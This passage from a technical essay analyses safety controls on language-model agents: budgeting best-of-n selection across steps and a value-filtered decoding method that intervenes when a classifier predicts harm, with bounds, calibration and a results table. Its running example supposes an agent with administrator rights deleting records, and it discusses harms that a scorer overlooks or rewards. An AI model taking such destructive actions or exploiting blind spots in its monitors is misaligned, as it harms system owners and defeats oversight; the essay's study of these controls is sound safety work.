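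When an agent must choose each action before taking it, a developer can limit selection over the whole run. If the agent chooses among n₁ candidates at one step and n₂ at another, the maximum ratio is at most n₁ × n₂ × …, with steps without selection counting as 1. The developer can set a limit N on this product and stop selection once another choice would exceed it. The agent can decide during the run which steps to use selection on, because the product stays within N along every possible path.

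The earlier rule n ≤ B/p then applies to N, so N can be at most 100 in the running example. This allows six choices between two candidates (N = 64) or two choices among ten (N = 100). Two choices among 16 would make N 256 and raise the limit on harm to 0.26%.

Staying within the budget loses most of the benefit of selecting at every step. In the ten-block model, a budget of 16 allows four choices between two candidates, which gain 0.71 standard deviations in total, or one choice among 16, which gains 0.56. Selecting among 16 whole responses gains 1.77 with the same maximum ratio. In a run of 200 turns, six choices have little effect unless a few turns largely determine the outcome. Choosing among several plans at the start may be one such case, and the rest of the run can then proceed without selection.

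An agent might use up this budget in the first few turns, as Cohen and colleagues' silent teachers did with most of their KL budget, but its expected harm would still be at most N times the base's.

#### Intervening only on predicted harm

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose intervening on the base model only when harm looks likely. Their filter uses a classifier that estimates V, the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model writes the rest. The model draws a token, and the filter accepts it if V is at least a threshold c. Otherwise the model draws up to 39 more candidates, and the filter takes the first acceptable one, or the one with the highest V if all of them fail.

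If V is exact and some acceptable token is always available, filtered responses are at least as safe as unfiltered ones on average. Removing the tokens with the lowest V raises the average V at that step, and V at the end of a response is 1 if it is safe and 0 if not. Einbinder and colleagues also limit needless interference. For a prompt with harm rate p, the chance that V falls below c during a response that would have been safe is at most

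c/(1 − c) × p/(1 − p).

In the server example, V is 0.9 once the agent has administrator rights, so a filter with c = 0.95 rejects that step and the records are never deleted. The formula allows needless interference in up to 0.019% of safe runs. The true figure is 0.009%, since most runs with administrator rights would have ended well.

The paper does not limit the maximum ratio, but its result implies a different protection against harms that the classifier misses. The filter interferes with at most p/(1 − c) of all responses, including the unsafe ones. Until it rejects something, the text is exactly what the base model would have written. Any other harm can therefore become more common by at most the share of responses that the filter interferes with, which is 0.02% or less in the server example. This limit doesn't grow with the number of tokens, but it is added to the base model's harm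 rate, so it is useful only when interference is very rare.

In practice V is an estimate, so the guarantee of greater safety no longer holds. The limit on needless interference can still hold. Einbinder and colleagues record the lowest estimate of V in each of several hundred safe responses, the calibration set, and set c so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen fraction α of them. This works with any classifier, provided the safe responses in use resemble those in the calibration set.

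Tests of the filter used small open models, and a second model judged whether each response was safe. Results on two of the datasets show the effect of different values of α.

| Allowed interference with safe responses (α) | Unsafe responses, HH-RLHF | Unsafe responses, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 16% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 13.5% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| 45% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 65% | 4% | 7.5% |
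| 85% | 4% | 5% |

The filter lowered harm substantially only when it could interfere with a large share of safe responses. At α = 5%, it made no measurable difference. The standard errors are one to three percentage points, and the judge disagreed with the researchers on about 9% of a sample of 280 responses, so the smaller differences mean little. Sometimes the filter made things worse, as when the base model's answer to a question about emotional manipulation stayed harmless but the filtered answer went on to list manipulative tactics.

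These results show that choosing tokens one at a time can reduce a harm that the scorer measures. They don't test the case n^B describes, where the scorer overlooks or rewards the harm. The filter's additive limit covers overlooked harms, but with α at 45% it is far too weak to matter for harms that occur once in 100,000 responses.

The filter also needs training data for each kind of harm. To train the classifier, the researchers sampled and labelled 16 to 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. A harm that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 responses would appear about once in those 80,000 to 120,000 responses.

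A developer with a good classifier for common harms can combine the filter with ordinary best-of-n by drawing n complete filtered responses and keeping the best. If the filter affects a share s of responses, a harm that the classifier misses, with a base rate of p, occurs at most n × (p + s) of the time. With n = 16, p at 1 in 100,000 and s at 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.18%, and almost all of it comes from the filter.
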